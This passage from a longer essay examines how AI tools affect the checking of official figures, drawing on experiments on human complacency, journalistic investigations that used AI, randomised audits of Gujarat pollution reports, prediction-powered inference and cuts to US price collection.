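AI tools make fewer factual mistakes than they did in 2023 and will probably keep improving, but people tend to check less when they seldom find errors. Suppose an AI tool puts 100 errors into a ministry's briefings in a year, and officials catch 60 percent of them and miss 40. A better version makes only 20 errors, but the officials have come to trust it, so they catch 10 percent and miss 18. Fewer errors get through in total, but the chance that officials miss any given error rises from 40 percent to 90 percent.

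*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become less watchful. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes in a cloudy picture. A blue box marked the shape that an AI system had supposedly identified as the T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, so they could set the accuracy anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. They analysed results from 208 people.

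People did better overall with a more accurate tool. But when the tool drew a box around the wrong shape, people using the 95 percent accurate tool were significantly more likely to accept it than people using the 50 percent accurate one, although they only had to look inside the box to check. When the tool overlooked a T and drew no box, people had to search the picture for it themselves. They did badly at this however accurate the tool was, and worse than people who had no AI. A wrong box is like a false fact, and an overlooked T is like a missing one.

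The evidence that people become more complacent when a tool is more accurate is suggestive but not strong. Each person who used the 95 percent accurate tool saw only two false alarms, in which the tool drew a box around a shape in a picture that had no T. In a larger experiment by Matzen and colleagues, with tools between 70 and 90 percent accurate, people again noticed fewer errors as accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant.

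Better evidence shows that people overlook rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory study in which people missed 7 percent of targets that appeared half the time, 16 percent of those that appeared a tenth of the time, and 30 percent of those that appeared once in a hundred times. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped images of known cancers into a radiology practice's normal workload, and the radiologists missed more of them than in a test set where cancers were common. An AI tool's occasional errors are also rare targets, so experiments in which the tool is wrong a third or half of the time may overestimate how many errors people catch at work.

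Checking less is not always careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to waste as little time as possible, counting both the time spent checking an AI draft and the time that missed errors cost later. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error if there is one, c the minutes lost if it gets through, and R the minutes needed to fix it. If p is the chance that the draft still contains an error the worker has not found, another minute of checking saves about p(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking is worth the time until that saving drops to one minute, which happens when

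p = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The worker should stop when p is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. This threshold gives the following results for tools of different quality.

| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12.3 minutes | 92 percent | 8.5 |
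| 1 percent | 0.8 minutes | 15 percent | 8.5 |
| 0.5 percent | None | None | 5 |

The tool in the second row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first, but the worker misses just as many because they cut back on checking enough to offset the improvement. The number of missed errors falls only when the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

This depends on the worker knowing how often the tool is wrong. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent. Although nobody has shown that people follow the formula, Lijo tried the idea on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. The reviewer missed no wrong figures when it had the true error rate, but it left a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs when he told it that errors were ten times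 rarer than they were.

The model also assumes that the worker cares about all the harm from a missed error, which usually falls on other people. An official who passes on a wrong number may lose an hour explaining it, while the public suffers the consequences. If c is 60 minutes instead of 600, the threshold rises to 10 percent (5/50), and the official would not bother to check a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong.

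### Whether the remaining errors cancel out

For many purposes, 18 errors are still better than 40. A wrong diagnosis harms one patient regardless of what mistakes other doctors make, so a hospital should prefer 18 errors and not keep a worse tool just to keep its staff alert. In Matzen and colleagues' experiment, too, people made the fewest mistakes overall with the most accurate tools.

An indicator's accuracy also depends on whether the errors are scattered or all point the same way. Suppose a health ministry uses AI to read clinic reports and add up the deaths, and each uncaught error changes the total by 10. If there are 40 errors, each equally likely to raise or lower the total, most of them cancel out and the total will typically be off by about 63 deaths (10 times the square root of 40). If 18 errors all lower the total, it will be 180 too low. It would typically take about 324 scattered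 errors to put the total off by that much.

An AI tool's errors can easily be similar to one another. When the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study changed the scope of a conclusion, they nearly always broadened it, and everyone who pasted the same question into the car-search tool got the same answer. A single model used in 40 clinics might misread the same phrase every time, whereas 40 clerks would misread reports in different ways. People can also make one-sided errors, as the police in Birmingham did when they exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam.

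People can correct for a one-sided error once they know about it, as many Argentines did with the official inflation rate.

All these experiments test single answers. The doctors had 75 minutes, and the researchers knew the right diagnosis. None of the experiments shows whether people would notice an indicator that drifts over years, when no single figure looks wrong. The errors in such a drift all go in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Researchers could show people ten yearly reports in an afternoon and see who notices the drift, but noticing it would be much easier than in an office, where the person who reads the tenth report may never have seen the first.

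## Investigations in which AI uncovered what official accounts missed

AI tools can also bring people closer to the facts by searching raw material that nobody has time to go through. The software that copied supermarket prices in Argentina did a simple version of this, and journalists now do it with satellite images, police files and death records. The Pulitzer Prizes for journalism require entrants to disclose any use of AI. In 2026 a record eight honourees disclosed it, mostly for searching large sets of documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners*. The Associated Press, for example, used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. These reporters already had the documents and could open any that the model pointed to, whereas a reporter who asks a chatbot for background gets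 whatever it finds.

### Bomb craters in southern Gaza

When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Israel told civilians to go south for safety (Business Insider, 2023). Calling an area safe is a kind of rating, and families used it to decide where to shelter. In December, the New York Times reported that Israel had routinely dropped 2,000-pound bombs in the south during the first six weeks of the war.

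The newspaper's visual investigations team searched satellite images for the craters using Picterra, a commercial platform for training software to find objects in aerial pictures. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) describes how the reporters marked craters by hand until the software could find similar shapes by itself. Ishaan Jhaveri, a reporter on the team, said they used AI because a manual search would have taken too much time away from other work.

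The tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. According to the Times's account, quoted in *AI useful as tool to detect patterns but humans must verify results*, reporters looked at every candidate and threw out shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They measured the rest and kept the 208 that were about 40 feet or more across, a size that experts said typically only 2,000-pound bombs produce.

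Only about one candidate in eight passed review, but some of the rejected ones were presumably real craters from smaller bombs, so the tool's error rate was probably lower than seven in eight. For this kind of search, a tool that flags too much is better than one that flags too little. At a minute per candidate, a reporter could judge all 1,600 in about 27 hours. A stricter tool that flagged only 300 would save more than 20 of those hours, but nobody would look at the craters it missed.

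Residents of southern Gaza knew they were being bombed, but each could describe only the craters nearby, and an official could call any one of them an exception. The satellite search let reporters count craters across the whole area, much of which was too dangerous to visit during the war. The search could not show what each bomb had been aimed at or whom it killed. When the Times asked the Israeli military about the bombing, a spokesperson replied that "questions of this kind will be looked into at a later stage", according to The Daily Beast.

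### Deaths in American prisons and jails

American law requires the Justice Department to collect a record of everyone who dies in prison, in jail or during an arrest. The department publishes totals but rarely details of individual deaths. In November 2024 The Marshall Project (2025), a non-profit newsroom that covers criminal justice, found that one of the department's web pages let visitors download the full records, including names, probably because of a configuration error. The newsroom copied 25,393 records covering four years. The department blocked the downloads shortly afterwards.

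Each record gives a "manner of death", which an official picks from eight categories, and most also have a short description of what happened. The two often disagreed. For instance, several deaths described as capital punishment were not categorized as executions. Reading all 21,675 records from prisons and jails at half a minute each would take about 180 hours. People could have done that, but few newsrooms would have paid for it.

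The Marshall Project used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Heart attack" and "cardiac arrest" have no word in common but end up close together. To measure how close two lists a and b are, the newsroom used their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For lists of two numbers instead of 3,072, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of zero.

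A second program sorted the descriptions into groups. Reporters read through each group, set aside the entries that belonged there, and ran the program again on the rest. This gave them a list of causes of death, which they matched to the official categories. The software then assigned every description to the cause it most resembled. It flagged an entry for a person to read if the similarity was below 0.3, if the two best matches were within 0.02 of each other, or if the description and the assigned cause had no words in common.

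The Marshall Project's *How People Are Dying In America's Prisons and Jails* (2025) reports that the official category did not fit the description in more than a third of cases. Of 940 deaths listed as accidents, fewer than 100 belonged in that category. Some of these errors are less sinister than they sound. Federal rules put Covid-19 deaths and overdoses under "Other", but officials had recorded most of the Covid deaths as natural and more than half of the drug deaths as accidents. An earlier version of the rules had told them to record drug deaths that way. Still, if someone had used the official total to study accidents in prison, about nine in ten of the deaths they counted would have belonged in another category.

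The AI analysis compared two parts of the same record, both supplied by the prisons and jails. If a jail wrote a misleading description, the software would have sorted it into the wrong group. The Marshall Project warns that some agencies may have worded descriptions to hide embarrassing details. In about 40 percent of cases, the description had too little detail to establish any cause.

The software also could not find deaths that were missing from the federal records. The newsroom found those by comparing the records with news reports and with lists kept by outside researchers, including one at Loyola University in New Orleans. At least 681 of the 1,847 deaths it knew about from these sources were missing. One was that of Joshua McLemore, who died of dehydration and malnutrition in 2021 after an Indiana jail had left him naked in solitary confinement for three weeks. The Marshall Project's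 *Why Doesn’t the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?* (2025) mentions no use of AI in this comparison, which mostly involves matching names.

Searching the records could do little to reveal deaths that were missing from them, as the figures for executions show. The government's data listed 18 executions, and the AI-assisted review found three more under the wrong category. The Death Penalty Information Center, which keeps its own list, has 70 for the same period. Some of the other 49 may be federal executions, since a different office collects data on deaths in federal custody, but someone reading the 21,675 descriptions could not have told that any were missing.

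The newsroom's findings have had little effect so far. The Justice Department did not comment on the record, and it has never used its power to withhold money from states that report deaths badly.

### Covid deaths outside hospitals

About 840,000 American death certificates from 2020 and 2021 list Covid-19. In March 2026, Mathew Kiang of Stanford, Andrew Stokes of Boston University and their colleagues estimated in *Science Advances* that this count missed more than 155,000 deaths. Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps* explains that they used death certificates from hospitals to check less reliable ones. Hospitals tested nearly every patient, so their certificates were usually right about Covid, while people who died at home often had no test.

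The researchers worked from some 5.7 million death records, according to Scientific American's *COVID probably killed 150,000 more people in its first two years*. They trained a model on hospital deaths to recognise which were due to Covid, then applied it to deaths elsewhere. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that among 1,000 people of similar age, health and county who died in hospital one winter, 300 died of Covid. If 1,000 similar people died at home, the model would predict 300 Covid deaths among them too. If only 120 of their death certificates list Covid, the model would estimate that 180 Covid deaths went uncounted, although it can't establish which 180.

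The gap was largest for deaths at home, where the model's estimate of Covid deaths was 160 percent above the official number, or about 111,000 more. In Alabama, the model's total for all settings was 67 percent above the official one. Boston University's explanations for the gaps include untrained investigators, a shortage of tests after death, and county coroners who need no medical background and may let their politics influence what they write.

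People checked the craters and the prison records one by one, but nobody could go back and test these bodies. The estimate therefore depends on whether people who died at home were like those who died in hospital. If Covid patients were more likely than others to reach a hospital, perhaps only 200 of the 1,000 people in the example died of Covid at home, and the model's estimate would be more than double the true undercount of 80.

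The best evidence against an error of that size is that the result was close to the federal government's estimates of excess mortality, which do not use the recorded causes of death. This agreement is not conclusive, because excess mortality also includes people who died after putting off treatment for something else. A model that attributed too many deaths to the virus could therefore have produced a similar number. Elizabeth Wrigley-Field, a co-author of the study, interprets the match as a sign that the virus itself caused most of the excess deaths.

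### Raw evidence and people who know where to look

In Gaza, the evidence was independent of the official account because the army's statements could not affect the size of a crater. The two studies of death records relied on documents that officials had written. They worked because only some parts of the record contained mistakes, so investigators could use the accurate parts to correct the rest.

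A government's own files can be good evidence against it if the officials who made them never expected the public to see them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained photographs that Syrian authorities had taken of prisoners who died under Bashar al-Assad. The photographs showed starvation and injuries, but most of the prisoners' death certificates gave the cause as cardiac or cardiorespiratory arrest. Pilar Guzmán's certificate in Puerto Rico gave a similar cause, but the Syrian authorities were hiding killings.

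Someone also had to know what to search for. "Missing in Chicago", the other 2024 Pulitzer winner that disclosed using AI, began with families who believed the police had neglected the disappearances of Black women. A court had ordered the release of thousands of police misconduct files, and 200 volunteers from the city labelled files to train a tool called Judy. Judy found 54 allegations about missing persons between 2011 and 2015, which two reporters used to guide the rest of their work. One of them, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, thought the volunteers understood the files in a way that hired labellers would not have.

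In other cases, reporters relied on witnesses before turning to satellite images. In October 2025 Reuters revealed a mass grave in the Syrian desert near Dhumair, where Assad's government had secretly moved bodies from another site. Cyprus Mail's *Forensic evidence points to Assad government’s secret transfer of bodies across Syria* (2025) notes that the reporters found the grave only after talking to more than a dozen people who had taken part in the transfer, including drivers and diggers. They then used over 500 satellite images to work out how large the site was and how fast the graves at the earlier site had emptied. A model might have detected the trenches without the witnesses, but the images alone would not have shown whose bodies were in them. After the report, Syria's new government put soldiers on guard at the grave and opened a criminal investigation, according to L'Orient Today's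 *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*.

This kind of evidence is becoming harder to use. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that investigators can get less footage than before and pay more for it, and that AI can now change small details in a real photograph. A reporter who finds a crater in a picture must check that the picture is genuine before measuring the crater.

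### What the tool passes over

When people review only what a model flags, they find its false alarms but not its misses. The Times acknowledged that Israel had probably used more of the bombs than the newspaper's investigation had found. But a minimum of 208 was enough to show that the area was not safe, just as the lowest estimate was enough to reject Puerto Rico's count of 64.

Missed allegations matter more when someone treats the count as a total. If the Chicago police had cited 54 allegations in four years as proof that officers rarely neglected missing people, they would have been assuming that Judy missed almost nothing. An agency could also run such a search on its own files and announce that it found no problem.

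The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the records the model did not flag. Suppose that 15,000 of the prison records raised none of the three warnings, and that reporters read 300 of them and found six in the wrong category. That 2 percent error rate suggests about 300 errors among the 15,000, though with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from roughly 110 to 650. Reading the sample would take an afternoon. The Marshall Project describes reading the groups at an earlier stage, but it does not describe a check of this kind on the final labels. An entry that the software misclassified without raising a warning could therefore have stayed wrong.

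Sampling is much worse at detecting rare misses. A random sample of 1,000 prison records would have had only about a 13 percent chance of including any of the three mislabelled executions. If the crater tool had missed 50 craters scattered over 10,000 map squares in which it had flagged nothing, someone would have to search about 600 random squares to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. This is a problem because AI helps most with finding rare things. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, without using the model. The Marshall Project did this when it read about 1,000 entries and found more than three-quarters of the descriptions inadequate.

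For rare targets, it takes less work to test the tool by first searching one area completely by hand. If reporters found 20 large craters in one district and the tool then found 16 of them, its detection rate would be about 80 percent, and its count of 208 would suggest a true total of around 260. An estimate based on only 20 craters would be rough, and it would be too low if the tool missed a larger share in other districts, for example on farmland rather than among buildings.

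People can check only so much distressing material. ICIJ's *An archive of death* and *Inside the Damascus Dossier* describe how twelve journalists examined a random sample of 540 of the Syrian photographs. No model chose the sample, so a model's errors in selecting images could not distort the result. A sample of that size gives percentages accurate to about five points at the 98 percent confidence level that ICIJ used. But one member of the data team could not bear to look at any more of the images after seeing thousands of them.

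People can also do the first review and have AI check it. For a 2026 Pulitzer entry about how American regulators handled cryptocurrency cases, New York Times reporters classified the cases and then had GPT-5 check their work. Having a model reread everything that people have set aside costs little, and the reporters need to look again only where its classification differs from theirs.

None of these checks can find something that no image or document recorded. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available evidence, counted the days on which ships docked at a grain terminal in occupied Crimea in the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Satellite photographs showed a ship on more than 100 days. A machine-learning program that searched radar images for ships added more than two dozen days, partly because radar works through cloud. GIJN, a network of investigative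 journalists, notes that the combined count is probably still too low because the radar satellite passed over less often. If a ship loaded under cloud and left before the next radar pass, rereading the rejected images would not reveal it, but a dockworker might remember it.

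## Random checks by people: the Gujarat pollution audits

When no image or document recorded what happened, someone has to go and look. Institutions often pay people to do this, but their reports can still be wrong. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors were supposed to visit factories three times a year to measure pollution, and many of the readings they reported had little to do with what the factories emitted. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial that got auditors to report far more truthfully. The trial began in 2009 and didn't involve AI, but it provides some of the best evidence on how to keep a check independent.

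### Auditors who depended on the factories

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Plants likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

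Many auditors charged less than the work cost. Taking and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Presumably many auditors skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

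- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-measured ones.

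Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, so the results show how they reported when they expected no check.

### What the second measurement found

The gap was very wide for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the legal maximum.

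| Particulate readings | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the limit | 7 percent | 59 percent |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Reformed system, just below the limit | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Under the old system, the auditors reported about 84 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, while the colleges found 56 percent. The colleges also found more very low particulate readings than the auditors did. An auditor who wanted to save money could write down a number just under the limit without checking whether the plant was clean.

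The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, which shows that they were already able to measure pollution properly.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the one on reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3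 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little reason to change.

Since the trial tested all four parts together, it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-measured became more accurate even at plants under the old system. Both findings suggest the re-measurement was important, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. About three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year under either system, so they had no filed readings to re-measure.

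### How many checks reveal a wrong number

A gap as large as Gujarat's takes very few checks to detect. Suppose an inspector measures particulates at five plants chosen at random. If only 7 percent of plants were over the limit, she would find two or more violators about 4 percent of the time. With the true figure of 59 percent, she would find two or more about 90 percent of the time. Regulators, auditors and plants had told the economists before the trial that the audits were unreliable. But they had no measurement of how unreliable the audits were, and the system didn't reward anyone for making one.

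Smaller gaps take more work. Imagine that a health ministry reports that 10 percent of a province's wells are unsafe, when the true figure is 15 percent. A researcher has inspectors test wells at random and compares the share of unsafe ones with the ministry's figure. The number of tests she needs is approximately

n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the reported rate and p₁ is the average rate the checks find. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm in either direction, too high or too low, to 5 percent (a two-sided test). Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap (80 percent power). For the wells, the top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357, or 0.889. Dividing by 0.05 gives 17.8, and squaring that gives about 316.

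Now suppose that some inspectors, instead of testing the water, ask an AI tool that takes its answers from the ministry's register. Those inspectors will report about 10 percent of wells as unsafe, like the ministry. If half of the checks are done this way, the average across all checks will be 12.5 percent (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15), and the gap that the researcher has to detect will shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

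| Share of checks that are look-ups | Average rate found | Checks needed | Real tests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 percent | 316 | 316 |
| Half | 12.5 percent | 1,201 | About 600 |
| Four fifths | 11 percent | 7,248 | About 1,450 |
| All | 10 percent | No number is enough | None |

Besides wasting the inspectors' time, look-ups pull the average towards the official figure, so when half of the checks are look-ups, the researcher needs nearly twice as many real tests as she would without them. If she knew which checks were look-ups, she could discard them and would need only 316 real tests. Inspectors should therefore record how they got each answer, which nobody did with the Copilot result in the West Midlands police plan.

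These figures assume that every well is equally likely to be in the sample, that the water tests are accurate, and that the ministry's 10 percent has no sampling error. They also assume that the wells' results are independent of each other. Neighbouring wells often draw on the same groundwater, so ten tests in one village provide less information than one test in each of ten villages, and a real survey would need more than 316 tests.

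If the ministry publishes its entry for each well, she can compare the records one by one, as Duflo and colleagues did with the pollution readings. Suppose the ministry's only errors are unsafe wells that it lists as safe, which would be 5 percent of all wells. Then 32 random tests have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95³² = 0.81). If half of the checks are look-ups, she needs 64 checks for the same chance. A single mismatch can't establish that the ministry's total is off by five points, but it identifies a well that anyone can test again. That is a good reason for governments to publish individual records where privacy allows.

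An inspector can use AI and still make an independent check. For example, she could photograph a test strip at the well and have an AI tool read its colour. The tool might misread some strips, but its mistakes would not come from the ministry's register. If she instead telephones the ministry and writes down what an official tells her, her check is not independent, even though she used no AI. AI adds to the danger mainly because many inspectors may use the same tool without realising that its answers come from the ministry.

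### Correcting a model with a small sample

AI can also make a small number of real measurements go further, provided that researchers use the measurements to find out how wrong the AI is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, describe a way to do this. A model estimates the answer for a large number of cases, and people measure a small random sample. The researchers average the model's estimates, then add the average error that they found in the sample:

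estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

N is the number of cases that only the model has assessed, and n is the number that people have also measured. f(x) is the model's estimate for a case, based on the information x it has, and y is the value people measured. The first sum runs over the N unmeasured cases and the second over the n measured ones.

Suppose a model uses geological maps and old reports to classify 20,000 wells, and it labels 11 percent of them unsafe. Inspectors then test another 400 wells, chosen at random, and find that the model missed 20 unsafe wells and wrongly labelled 4 safe ones as unsafe. The model therefore underestimated the unsafe share by (20 − 4)/400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15 percent.

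The margin of error combines the uncertainty from both groups:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the estimates / N + variance of the errors / n)

In this example, the margin of error is 2.4 points either way. If the researcher had used only the 400 tests, it would have been 3.5 points, and she would have needed about 845 tests to reduce it to 2.4. If she had relied on the model alone, she would have reported the wrong figure, 11 percent, with a margin of only 0.4 points.

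Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They tried their method on seven questions whose answers they already knew, and in every case, taking the model's estimates at face value produced a range that excluded the truth. Their own method saved a lot of work on some questions and little on others. To establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images, compared with 449 without the model. To detect deforestation in the Amazon, they needed data on what had happened on 21 parcels of land instead of 35. But to detect a link between income and private health insurance in California, they still needed 5,569 people's answers instead of 6,653. The method offers no advantage when the model is too inaccurate or has too few extra cases to assess. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that leaving out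 some of a model's estimates can give a better result than using them all.

The correction works no matter how bad the model is, but only if the measured cases are a random sample of the whole. If inspectors test only wells near a road, and the model makes most of its mistakes in remote villages, the correction will be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues can adjust for some known differences between the measured cases and the rest. For example, they used labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in 2014, when the proportion of plankton had changed. They describe more general changes as an open problem. If a flood contaminates wells in a new way, the researcher would be wise to draw a new sample.

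People must also measure the sample without relying on the model. Suppose inspectors copied the model's answer for half of the 400 wells. They would find only about half of its mistakes, so the corrected estimate would be 13 percent. The margin would shrink to 1.7 points because the model would seem more accurate than it is, and the range would no longer include the true 15 percent. If inspectors copied every answer, there would be no correction and the estimate would stay at 11 percent.

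### Inspectors who stay at their desks

Nobody seems to have measured how often inspectors or auditors secretly use AI instead of visiting a site. The closest comparison is the Gujarat auditors, many of whom apparently skipped measurements and made up readings without AI. The fabrication was detectable because so many readings fell just below the limit. An auditor could now ask a language model for readings that vary naturally and a convincing description of the boiler room.

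A second measurement would still expose these readings because it tests whether they are true, not whether they look plausible. If an auditor makes up ten readings, and each has a 20 percent chance of being measured again, the colleges have an 89 percent chance of re-measuring at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Whether that deters the auditor depends on the consequences, so the bonus and the threat of losing future work probably mattered.

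Duflo and colleagues mention another idea, from a theoretical paper by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random to see whether the person monitoring it notices. A researcher could try this with the wells by altering 20 entries in the copy of the register that inspectors and their AI tools can consult. Inspectors who looked up the answer instead of testing the water would repeat the false entries. If they repeated 12 of the 20, she could estimate that about 60 percent of the checks were look-ups, though 20 entries would give only a rough estimate. She would need to keep the altered copy away from anyone who drinks the water.

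Collusion could undermine either method. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who re-measure pollution might eventually start cooperating with the auditors, and a two-year trial was too short to show whether they would.

### Who pays for the visits

Running 316 well tests would cost about $10,500 before laboratory fees, at the earlier survey example's rate of $200 for a day of six visits. If inspectors charged for 7,248 checks but did four fifths of them from their desks, the same chance of detecting the error would cost about $240,000. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the benefits depend heavily on how much harm each unit of pollution does.

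Inaccurate measurements often benefit the people who would have to pay for accurate ones. Gujarat's industry sued to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use. The court kept the audits in place. The state later changed its scheme in response to the randomized trial, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

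India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that call for assigning auditors to projects at random but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. The rules also let companies commission audits. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final. This could stop a company from using a friendly auditor to overrule an inspector, but it also means that a negligent official's report stands even when an honest auditor contradicts it.

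The new system has been slow to start. The government chose an agency to run it in March 2026, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. At the end of May, the council was still telling prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon. Audits also depend on regulators to act on the findings, and Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in 2025.

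### Fewer price checks in the United States

Rich countries can also lose the people who do the measuring. Hundreds of American government employees check prices in shops and other businesses each month for the consumer price index, according to WBHM's *Why inflation data won’t include prices from these cities*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April 2025 and in Buffalo, New York, in June. It also suspended about 15 percent of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas it covers, according to the bureau's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the agency blamed a staffing shortage and told economists the cuts would last until a government hiring freeze ended.

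The BLS tested the effect of losing the three cities by removing their prices from past data. Over 77 months, the simulated annual inflation rate matched the published one in 52 months, was a tenth of a percentage point higher in 14 and a tenth lower in 11. The errors were small and went in both directions, which is reassuring about the national rate. But the simulation covered only the three cities, not the 15 percent cut elsewhere, and the BLS did not measure the effect on regional or product figures. If the suspended prices resembled the rest, losing 15 percent of a sample would widen its margin of error by about 8 percent. The loss would do more damage if prices in the dropped places were moving differently from the rest.

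A broader interruption came in the autumn, when Congress failed to pass a budget and much of the government shut down. The BLS collected no survey prices for October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Shutdown Leaves Gaps in October 2026 Inflation Comparisons* (2026). A year later, the agency had no survey prices from the previous October to compare with the new ones, so it could not publish an annual rate for October 2026, either for the overall index or for most of its components, according to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026).

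The staffing problem has also persisted. In July 2026, Heckman's *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* reported that cuts had hit the BLS and the Census Bureau hard and that experts expected the lost expertise to take time to replace. In August, Bobby Scott, a Democratic congressman, called for a hearing on staff losses and leadership vacancies at the agencies (Heckman 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*). The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* emphasizes a lack of money, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* also accuses the Trump administration of interference. Both think tanks lean left, and neither explanation involves AI.

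AI may make such cuts easier to defend, since a model can fill in missing prices at almost no cost. Statisticians could measure and correct the model's errors with a random sample of real prices, but they can no longer collect one for October 2025. Any software that was copying prices from shops' websites that month, as Cavallo's did in Argentina, would have kept a record of them. But if nobody recorded the price of a haircut in Buffalo that month, no inspector can check a model's estimate of it.
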